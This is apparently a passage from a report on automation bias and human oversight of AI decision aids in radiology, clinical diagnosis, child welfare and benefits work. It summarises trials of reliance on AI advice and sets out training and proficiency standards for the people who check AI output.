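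AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at these cases less often and more briefly, so some of them seem to have sided with the AI without examining the evidence properly.

### Why accurate predictions didn't help

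Radiologists can also give an AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised August 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. They assessed past chest X-rays with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without an AI's probability for each condition. The AI was from 2019 and used only the X-ray. It was more accurate than 78% of the participants, measured against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

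Seeing the AI's probabilities brought the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but the radiologists became no more accurate on average because gains and losses cancelled out. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain. It also improved among radiologists who had been unsure and fell among those who had been confident that the patient was healthy.

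According to Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and showed correlation neglect, treating its opinion and their own as independent even though both came from the same X-ray. In the researchers' model, correlation neglect can make a person worse off with advice than without it, but underweighting alone cannot.

The radiologists had read about the AI's accuracy, studied 50 examples of its output and passed a comprehension test, and only 16% considered it inaccurate. This general information was evidently not enough for them to use the AI well. They could still contribute, because the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their error by 4%. But Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's output with their own information properly, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

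This result is compatible with the mammography experiment. The same person can have low rates of both following good advice and rejecting bad advice. If a manager sees only that staff follow the AI too often and tells them to be more sceptical, they may reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

### Physicians working with language models

Diagnosing a patient from a written history is more open-ended than reading an image, and large language models have changed it quickly. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on written cases using ordinary reference sources, with or without GPT-4. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 clinicians a customised GPT-4 that made its own diagnosis, compared it with the clinician's and commented on where they differed.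 Some clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family physicians hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses.

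| Trial | When it ran | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | November–December 2023 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | December 2024–January 2025 | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 90% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | April–May 2025 | 62% | 75% | Similar to physicians with AI |

(Scores are comparable only within a row. The 92% comes from Sánchez. The 90% is from the abstract of Everett and colleagues, whose results section gives 87%.)

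In the 2023 trial, physicians had access to a system that scored far above them but gained almost nothing from it. The difference was two points, which could easily be chance. They may not have known how to question the system. In the second trial, clinicians relied less on asking good questions because they pasted in the whole case and the AI set out points of agreement and disagreement.

The improvement in the second trial is probably real but less certain than it appears in the table. The 75% is the score for the first answers of the clinicians who saw the AI second, so their rise to 82% also includes any benefit of looking at a case again. When they revised their final diagnosis and next steps, the score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, but neither group scored higher than the AI alone.

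*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a related trial in which 92 physicians made treatment and testing decisions between November 2023 and April 2024. Cusacovich and colleagues describe the benefit of GPT-4 assistance as modest.

### Signs of over-reliance in the simulated consultations

The 75% in the Spanish trial is the share of consultations in which any of up to three diagnoses was right. When only the physician's first choice was counted, the benefit was smaller and could be due to chance. Physicians without the AI had no reference sources, which they would have in practice. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

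In 51 of the consultations with AI, its main suggestion was wrong, and physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them (57%). The assistant also ran in the other consultations, but physicians couldn't see its suggestions. They still made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of the 47 cases where it was wrong (40%). The difference between the two rates might be chance. Judging by the 40% baseline, physicians would probably have made many of the 29 errors without the AI's advice, so not all of them should be counted as automation bias.

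Compared with the same baseline, displaying the AI's suggestion raised physicians' agreement with it by nearly the same amount whether the suggestion was right or wrong. By the study's counts, agreement rose from about 64% to 82% when the AI was right, and from 40% to 57% when it was wrong. The physicians became more accurate mainly because the AI was right more often than wrong.

The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest cases, and it lowered accuracy by about 8 points on the easiest quarter. However, the researchers judged difficulty by how well unaided physicians did in the same study, so chance would produce some of that pattern.

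These trials used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024, and newer models are much more capable. Better advice should raise the scores of physicians who use it, but the AI alone also becomes harder to beat. Suppose a new version of the AI in the caseworker example gets 950 cases right. Only the AI is right in 120 cases, and only the caseworker is right in 20. If the caseworker still accepts 80% of the AI's corrections and has 60% self-reliance, they end up with 938 right, which is 24 more than with the old AI but 12 fewer than the new AI gets alone. To beat the new AI with the same self-reliance, the caseworker would have to accept more than 90% of its corrections.

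### How reliance changes in service

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans over several years of ordinary work, whereas experiments last an hour or a few weeks. A US hospital system had introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A flagged scan moves to the top of the queue with an orange alert and a map of the suspicious area.

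In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right or had stopped checking. Patient mortality stayed roughly the same, so a large harm is unlikely, but a small one could have gone undetected.

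Individual radiologists differed greatly even after years of use. Some rejected half of the AI's flags and others almost none. The software also recorded how often they inspected an alert by moving the cursor over it. Radiologists who inspected 8% of alerts and those who inspected 45% both agreed with 81% of flagged clots, while those in between agreed with 91%. A supervisor could not tell from agreement alone whether a radiologist ignores the alerts or studies them.

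### Answering before or after the AI

People who answer first give an opinion that the AI hasn't influenced, and the organisation gets the record it needs to calculate the two rates. The evidence that answering first also makes people more accurate is weak. Everett and colleagues found slightly higher overall scores when the AI went first, though the difference could be chance. Clinicians in the AI-first group also took about a minute less per case, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points higher. In the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order affected the quality of diagnoses.

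The person's answer can also influence the AI's. When clinicians in the 2025 trial answered first, they pasted their answer into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering that answer, but the transcripts suggest that it didn't always do so. A clinician may then mistake the AI's agreement for independent confirmation. The system should therefore form its opinion without access to the person's answer before comparing the two.

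Having the person answer before seeing the AI's opinion makes most sense when they have evidence that the AI lacks, such as an interview with a claimant, because they might cut the interview short if they saw the AI's opinion early. For routine work, an organisation could require this on a random sample of cases, which would be enough to measure the rates. The organisation can also save time by interrupting the person only when the AI disagrees with them, as the alerts in PRAIM did.

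### Showing a probability or a verdict

A verdict such as "fraud" looks the same whether the AI is 55% or 99% sure. With a calibrated probability, the person can see which outputs deserve more doubt. *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that Dratsch suggested displaying probabilities to protect against automation bias.

The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues saw the AI's probabilities, and the uncertain ones made their judgements worse. People may move towards a figure such as 45% even when their own judgement was better. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found no clear average benefit from showing people the AI's confidence.

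Showing the AI's confidence as one of a few broad levels is probably better than showing only its verdict or an exact figure. In the fact-checking experiment, three levels worked about as well as the full probability. The organisation should stop showing the AI's uncertain outputs if its own records indicate that people do worse when they see them.

### Explanations

An explanation should help a person see when the AI's reasoning is wrong, but it can also simply make the AI more convincing. Schemmer and colleagues gave half of their participants hotel reviews with the words behind the AI's answer highlighted. These participants switched to the AI's answer in 38.9% of the cases where it was right (relative AI reliance), compared with 29.6% for the group without highlighting. They kept their own answer in 69.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance), compared with 71.9%,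 a difference that could be chance. They therefore discriminated a little, since they switched in only 31% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Advice raised their accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered the other group's by 1.6.

Other experiments show a less favourable trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations with two forms of advice, and people's final decisions improved by 2.1 and 3.8 points. However, people followed both right and wrong advice more often, to a similar extent, and explanations did not measurably help them tell the two apart. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without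 explanations and 37.7% with them.

If the AI is usually right, an explanation that merely persuades people will still raise their average accuracy by making their answers more like the AI's. But this is little help when the people are experts employed to catch the AI's mistakes.

Showing people the evidence itself may be more useful than showing them the AI's explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is a correlation, and sceptical people may simply be more inclined to check the evidence. Still, a benefits officer can compare a quoted payslip with the claim, but has much less to check in a fluent paragraph about why the claim looks suspicious.

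### Making people stop and think

Some systems make people think before they can accept advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of doing this with people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click to request it. They accepted wrong suggestions less often than people given ordinary explanations, but still accepted some.

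Participants liked the most effective versions least. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking, so the measures may be least useful to those who need them most. A caseworker with 80 files to finish will probably learn to click through a compulsory pause. It seems sensible to use these measures only where accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm, and to check whether people still change their minds after the pause.

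### Withholding advice on some cases

People can tire of an adviser that comments on everything. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied 455 people who made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group got AI advice every time. The other group was told that its AI advises only when it can help, and the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

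| | Advice every time | Advice withheld twice |
|---|---|---|
| People who considered themselves expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-described experts, the top 30% on a questionnaire, also found the task less mentally demanding when the AI sometimes withheld advice. Withholding some advice seems to have kept them receptive to the rest, because those who got advice every time accepted less of it as the experiment went on. The drop among everyone else could be due to chance. How expert people thought they were predicted how they responded to the withheld advice, but their actual accuracy did not.

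The advice in this experiment was always correct, and the researchers chose at random when to withhold it. The results therefore show that withholding some advice can make confident people more willing to accept good advice, but the experiment didn't test whether they can reject bad advice. In practice an organisation would withhold the AI's least reliable outputs, and the radiology results suggest that this would help. The organisation would also have to explain what a missing output means, because a radiologist could easily take the absence of an alert as a sign that the scan is normal when the AI was merely unsure.

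### Advice that fits a stereotype

The two rates are averages, so they can hide differences in how people treat advice about different groups. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), call one such pattern selective adherence. An official follows advice when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned and is more willing to question it when it doesn't. The official, whose discretion should correct the AI's errors, then corrects them mainly for people from favoured groups.

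Three experiments in the Netherlands used decisions about teachers' contracts. In the first, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People followed negative advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human.

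The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also differ from the public for other reasons. The evidence for selective adherence among officials is therefore weaker than one might expect from the idea's popularity. The experiments also compared algorithms with human advisers, so they don't show that officials can resist wrong advice from an algorithm.

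An office can check its own decisions for the pattern. Suppose officials first clear 200 claimants whom the AI then wrongly flags for fraud, 100 from the majority population and 100 from a minority. If the officials stand by their decision for 75 of the majority claimants and 45 of the minority claimants, relative self-reliance is 60% overall, as in the opening example. An office that checks only this average would miss that 55 innocent people in the minority group face an accusation, compared with 25 in the majority.

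## What practitioners who are not machine-learning specialists need to know

A physician can use an AI system without knowing how to build one, but people disagree about how much else physicians should learn about the systems they use. NIST holds that the challenge is to use practitioners' expertise rather than to teach them what AI can do. Others hold that experts can't judge an AI's output without training.

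There is a good case for NIST's position. A practitioner mainly contributes evidence and judgement that the AI lacks, which a course on AI doesn't provide. If physicians need special knowledge to read an output safely, the designers can often fix the output instead. General information about an AI also has a poor record. For example, it wasn't enough to help the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

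The case for training is strongest where the expert and the AI disagree. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 systematic review, notes that two physicians who disagree can explain their reasoning and find each other's blind spots, but a physician who disagrees with an algorithm doesn't know how much weight to give its opinion. (A language model will offer reasons if asked, but they may not be what produced its answer.) *Physician’s autonomy in the face of AI support* adds that physicians need more than information about the AI; they must also be able to fit its output into their own reasoning and explain the result to a patient.

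The two sides disagree less than they seem to. NIST itself recommends training materials, and neither side wants physicians to study data science. The remaining practical question is which things experts can work out from their own field and which they have to be told.

### What field expertise catches

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at its child-welfare hotline, where call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. The workers have the caller's account and hundreds of items of data about the family. The tool condenses the data into a score from 1 to 20. It predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. If the removal score reaches 18, a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

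The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so call workers had seen some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017 and leave out calls the law required the county to investigate.

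| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Recalculated removal score of 18 or more, before the tool | 58% |
| Recalculated removal score of 18 or more, with the tool | 71% |
| Displayed removal score of 18 or more | 66% |
| Displayed removal score of 18 or more by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% |

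The tool changed which families got a visit, but the county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its launch. Call workers used the score but didn't always follow it. When the recalculated removal score was 18 or more, they investigated about the same share of calls whatever score the screen showed, even one that was more than 12 points too low.

The investigators' findings support the workers' judgement. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case in more than half of those where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

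The workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families the tool had flagged by mistake, although some of those families may have needed a visit anyway. Most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones. The workers may not have recognised that any score was wrong, since they would have produced much the same pattern by giving the score some weight and the family's records more.

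That last possibility supports NIST's position, because it would mean the workers could correct the AI without understanding it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers had learned the job before the tool existed and could still open the original records, which held the correct data. They leave open whether people hired later would do as well.

Later studies of the tool had similar findings. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of decisions at the hotline. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and the workers reduced it to 9%. A smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the decisions were more accurate. In the same year Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed the workers. How far they relied on the score depended on what they knew about the family,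 pressure from the organisation and their beliefs about what the tool could do. Expertise in child welfare won't correct mistaken beliefs about the tool.

### What it doesn't supply

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether experts learn an AI's faults simply by using it, in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician decided whether to give an invented drug to 60 fictitious patients, and found out immediately whether each patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as much less sensitive. In fact the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

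| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recover without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Physicians' effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Physicians' effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |

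Most physicians kept believing the labels, and in the second experiment they also came to believe that a useless drug worked. Acting on the labels made these errors harder to discover. When the drug did nothing, the average physician left only 6 or 7 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so they had little chance to see how often such patients recovered without it.

The set-up was artificial. The physicians had no symptoms or medical history to go on, and they could reasonably assume at first that somebody had validated the AI. This makes the contrast with Allegheny informative, because the call workers there had separate evidence about each family, while the physicians had only the AI's label and the outcomes. Expertise seems to protect people from an AI's errors when it gives them their own view of the case, but it doesn't reliably help them learn from experience where the AI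 goes wrong.

An output can also be unclear to someone very good at the underlying task. *Redefining intelligence* describes a Dutch dermatologist who uses an algorithm to assess photographs of moles. He judged one mole harmless and said that the algorithm's low percentage confirmed this. The researcher asked him what percentage would count as high, which a doctor can't know just from being skilled at recognising melanoma.

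### What to teach and what to leave out

Training should cover the facts about a system that practitioners can't get from their own field. For a benefits officer whose AI flags possible fraud, they might look like this (the details are invented):

| What to teach | What the officer learns |
|---|---|
| What information the AI had | It uses the application form and payment records, but not the interview notes |
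| Where it is often wrong | It flags too many people with several part-time jobs, because their income varies |
| Its operating boundary | Nobody has tested it on claims with foreign pensions, so officers ignore its output on those |
| What the number means | Of 100 claims that scored above 80 last year, 35 were fraudulent |
| What to do in a disagreement | Check the payslips, then ask a colleague if the doubt remains |
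| How to report a suspected fault | Send the claim number to a named person, who must reply |

A course for these practitioners can leave out network architectures, training algorithms and programming, just as a physician can order a blood test without knowing its chemistry. The physician should still know what can make the result falsely high. Instruction in writing prompts is useful only to people who will write them.

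General AI literacy is a poor substitute for these facts. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a role-playing exercise about how language models learn. The trained group scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale and the control group 51.4, with the largest gain in knowledge about data. The trained group scored 5.53 on recognising when an AI is trying to persuade them and the control group 5.42, a difference that could easily be chance. The participants weren't practitioners, but the result suggests that a course shouldn't be judged by a general literacy score.

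Examples also help users remember facts about the system. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of physicians who received diagnostic advice, suggests introducing new users to an AI through a library of test cases chosen to show its strengths and weaknesses. The cases should include the correct answers so that users can see when the AI was wrong.

### How to explain "malignancy 0.7"

Suppose an AI that assesses photographs of skin lesions displays "malignancy 0.7". The physician first needs to know whether 0.7 is a calibrated probability or only ranks the lesion relative to others. If it is only a ranking, a label such as "high" would be less misleading. If it is calibrated, about 70% of lesions with that score are malignant, but only among patients similar to those the developers used for calibration.

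The physician's own patients may be different. Imagine that the developers calibrated the system at a specialist clinic where 30% of lesions were malignant, and that a general practice where the figure is 5% now uses it. If malignant and harmless lesions each look the same in both places, the correction is:

Odds in the practice = displayed odds × (usual odds in the practice ÷ usual odds in the clinic)

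The displayed odds are 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. The usual odds are 0.05 / 0.95 in the practice and 0.3 / 0.7 in the clinic. Multiplying the displayed odds by the practice's usual odds and dividing by the clinic's gives odds of 0.29, or a probability of 22%.

| Displayed score | Probability of cancer in the clinic | Probability of cancer in the practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 11% |
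| 0.2 | 20% | 3% |

If both places refer patients whose risk is above 10%, a patient with a score of 0.7 needs a referral in both. A physician in the practice who misreads that score would frighten the patient but still make the right decision. If the score were 0.2, the same mistake would lead to a needless referral.

Nobody should expect a physician to do this arithmetic during a consultation. The overseer should have the display corrected for local patients, and check the correction against what happened to them. The explanation beside the number could then be short:

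> In practices like this one, about 22 of every 100 lesions with this score are malignant. We refer patients when the figure is 10 or more. The AI had only the photograph, with no information about the patient's history or whether the lesion has changed. Nobody has tested the AI on lesions under a nail.

Training should also cover how physicians should use their own evidence. If the patient says the lesion doubled in size over the summer, that is new information and should raise the estimate above 22%. If the physician thinks the lesion looks suspicious, the estimate should rise much less, because the AI's figure already reflects most of what is visible in the photograph.

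### Documentation, and practitioners' part in testing

NIST recommends operational documentation that covers known risks and what lies outside the operating boundary. It also suggests that organisations record whether they have explained that machine errors may differ from human ones. For example, a physician who knows how junior colleagues go wrong may expect an AI to fail on the same difficult cases, but it might fail on an easy one because there is a ruler in the photograph.

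Developers often publish a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose and test results. This is useful to a buyer, but a practitioner needs a page more like the table above, written in the language of the field, with the software version and a date. The vendor can supply the list of inputs and the test conditions. Only the organisation can say how the system performs on its own cases and whom to call about a fault.

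It is less obvious how much of the input data to show. The Allegheny tool displayed only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the data behind it might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have led workers to trust the summary and stop opening the records. One way to reduce that risk is to link each displayed value to the original record, so that workers can check it with one click.

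Practitioners can find many of these problems before launch. NIST advises organisations to include practitioners in prototyping and testing, under realistic conditions, so they can help define the system's operating boundary and acceptable performance. Developers can count a system's errors, but they may not know which ones are dangerous or what information is missing. For example, several physicians could work through recent cases on the actual screen, with the usual time limits, and record each fact they used that the AI didn't have. Their notes would also provide examples for training.

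The people who test an AI tool should include some sceptics. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, a 2026 study of a course on AI, reports that the physicians who enrolled were already inclined to use it. Such physicians may tolerate a confusing display that their colleagues would be unable to use.

### What the training trials found

The best-known evidence for training physicians in AI comes from Pakistan. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a team led by the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi trained 60 physicians, then randomly assigned them to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. The trial ran from December 2024 to May 2025, and 58 physicians completed it. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage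 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time per case.

This is a large effect. Goh and colleagues had found a gain of only two points in a similar trial without such training. Every physician in the Pakistani trial had the training, so the trial measured the effect of access to the model and can't show how much the training contributed. Without AI, physicians scored 43% in Pakistan and 74% in the earlier trial. Much of the larger gain probably came from having more room to improve, although the two trials used different models and their scores aren't strictly comparable.

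Physicians can benefit from AI with little preparation. The Spanish family physicians studied by Cusacovich and colleagues did better with AI after only a 30-minute introduction to the interface, though their comparison group had no reference sources.

The trained physicians in Pakistan scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone, so the course hadn't taught them to get the most from the model. But physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, Qazi's university in Lahore. Qazi attributes this to warning signs and context that the model seems to have missed.

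A second trial by Qazi's team, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested what happens when the advice is wrong. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, half received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations on six cases, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

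| | Unaltered advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The scores are averages over all six cases, three of which came with flawed advice. If the sound advice on the other three helped both groups equally, the flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by about 28 points per case. Twenty hours of training evidently didn't protect them from bad advice.

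However, automation bias does not explain all of that loss. The comparison group had good advice on the same cases, and physicians with no advice would probably also have scored below 84.9%. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented a larger loss or done nothing.

Warnings about particular cases seem to help even after training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy, and a rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

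The case ratings came from three other language models, so they gave these physicians additional evidence as well as a reminder to be careful. Other models may also detect a planted error more easily than a natural one, which they might make too. If all the models make the same mistake, a green light could do harm. Still, as in the earlier findings, physicians in the trial benefited from knowing which output to doubt.

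Simple instruction about automation bias can help somewhat. *Check the box!* describes an earlier flight-simulator study in which people who learned about the bias and were told to verify the system performed better than a control group. Working in a crew instead of alone did not reduce the bias. A warning takes a few minutes and is worth including, but its value for physicians or caseworkers is uncertain. None of the physician trials here randomised the training itself, so they cannot show whether a course works.

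### Learning from outcomes

Most experiments on AI advice give people little chance to learn. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only 10 studies included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case (outcome feedback).

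The table compares people working with AI against whichever does better alone, the people or the AI. A positive figure indicates that the combination did better than either, which is called complementarity. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which show how uncertain each estimate is.

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | g = 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | g = −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
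| Studies with AI explanations | g = 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | g = −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback whether to believe them. This is plausible. A benefits officer who reads that the AI flagged a claim because of a recent change of address can't tell whether that is a good reason until they see, for example, that 18 of 20 such claims were honest.

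The evidence for combining explanations with feedback is still thin. The estimate of 0.30 is based on 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. When people received explanations, the estimated difference between having feedback and not having it was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

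The experiments by Vinas and colleagues show that people can fail to learn even from immediate feedback. The physicians got no explanation from the AI and no information about a patient that might show when a label was wrong. Because some patients recovered and others didn't regardless of the label, the physicians could learn very little from a single result. Berger and colleagues expect learning to suffer when feedback is noisy or useful clues are missing, as in these experiments, and also when feedback arrives late.

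At work, feedback on a decision often arrives late, as in cancer screening, or never. After Allegheny County launched its child-welfare screening tool, it investigated about 45 of every 100 calls. Investigators opened a new case for about 9 of these, linked 10 to an existing case and took neither step for about 25. For the 55 calls without an investigation, the worker usually learned nothing unless someone reported the family again. If a family gets help and the child comes to no harm, nobody can tell whether the help prevented harm or the original score was too high.

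One person also sees far too few of the AI's errors to notice a pattern. Suppose a benefits officer handles 20 claims a day, the AI is wrong on 2% of them, and the office eventually learns the truth about one claim in ten. The officer will see a confirmed error about once every 25 working days, so someone has to collect the errors from the whole office and share them.

An organisation can train practitioners on old cases with known outcomes. For each case, the practitioner answers, sees the AI's output and explanation, gives a final answer and then immediately learns the correct one. The set should include cases that the office reviewed at random, because cases that reached an investigation or an appeal are not typical. It also needs a higher proportion of AI errors than ordinary work, so that practitioners see enough of them to learn from. Practitioners should be told this, along with the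 AI's true error rate, so that they don't finish the course trusting it too little.

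## Defining a proficiency standard

A proficiency standard is a written statement of what a person in a given role must be able to do with an AI system, how well and under what conditions. A record of completed courses can't replace it, because training doesn't guarantee proficiency. In Qazi's second trial, flawed AI advice misled the Pakistani physicians despite their 20 hours of training.

An organisation can write a standard in five steps:

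1. List the decisions that each role takes under the chosen use.
2. List the ways the system fails, how often each failure happens and what harm it does.
3. For each failure, work out what the person could notice and what they should then do.
4. Set the level the person must reach and the conditions under which they must reach it.
5. State the authority, time and information that the role needs.

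The third step is the hardest, because a particular person may have no way to notice some failures. For example, readers in deferred use don't see the cancers that the AI wrongly clears. In PRAIM, the German screening study, radiologists found a cancer in only about one in 7,700 of the examinations tagged "normal". Even if a programme gave each reader 250 of these examinations a year, a reader would see such a cancer only about once every 31 years. A standard for readers can't cover that failure, so it belongs in the standard for the overseer, who has to look for it by auditing cleared cases.

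Other failures need a change to the system. If software can reject a blurred image, the organisation shouldn't rely on a tired person to spot it.

### Setting the level

The most important figure is usually the required catch rate. This is the share of the AI's errors reaching a person that the person must correct, and it depends on how many misses the organisation will tolerate:

Required catch rate = 1 − (misses the organisation tolerates ÷ AI errors that reach the person)

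Suppose an AI refers 43,000 mammograms a year to human readers, about 600 of them with cancer, and marks suspicious areas on the images. In 60 of the cancer cases it marks nothing or marks the wrong place, although a good reader could see the tumour. If the programme tolerates 12 misses a year from this cause, its readers must catch at least 48 of the 60, or 80%.

The organisation then has to check that people can reach this figure. In the earlier example of advisory use, the caseworker working alone was right in only 60 of the 100 cases that the AI got wrong. Their catch rate could not exceed 60%, however carefully they weighed the advice, and in practice it was 36%. An organisation can find this upper limit by giving good practitioners a set of cases that the AI got wrong, without showing them its output.

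If mammogram readers could catch at most 65% of tumours, a standard of 80% would fail most of the staff or tempt someone to make the test easier. A second reader might close the gap. Two readers who each catch 65% would together catch 88% if their misses were unrelated, but only 65% if they always missed the same tumours. If a second reader doesn't close the gap, the programme needs a better AI or a different configuration.

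A catch rate also needs a limit on false alarms, since a reader who recalled every woman would catch every cancer.

### What changes between the three uses

| | Autonomous use | Deferred use | Advisory use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Operator who photographs eyes for a retinopathy AI | Radiologist who reads the mammograms the AI hands over | Caseworker who sees a fraud warning |
| Main decisions | Whether the patient is within the operating boundary, whether to retake an image, when to stop | The case itself, and whether the handover suggests a fault | The case itself, and how much weight to give the warning |
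| Main measure | Share of patients outside the boundary whom the operator refers without using the AI | Catch rate on handed-over cases, with a limit on false alarms | Catch rate, and share of correct advice followed |
| What the standard can't ask | To spot a wrong result for a particular eye | To find errors in cases the AI kept | To correct errors the caseworker would have made alone |

In autonomous use, the operator's standard contains little about the field itself. Whoever audits the AI's decisions needs a separate standard.

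Advisory use needs a minimum for both measures, because the caseworker could reach the maximum catch rate of 60% simply by ignoring all advice.

### An example for a screening reader

This standard is for a radiologist who makes the decision when an AI hands over an examination. The product and all the figures except the cancer rate are invented.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 4.2 of the AI, with the current viewer, at the programme's four sites |
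| Decisions | Recall the woman, don't recall her, ask for new images, or send the examination to a second reader |
| What the reader must detect | Tumours that the AI left unmarked or marked in the wrong place, harmless areas that it marked, inadequate images, and women outside the operating boundary |
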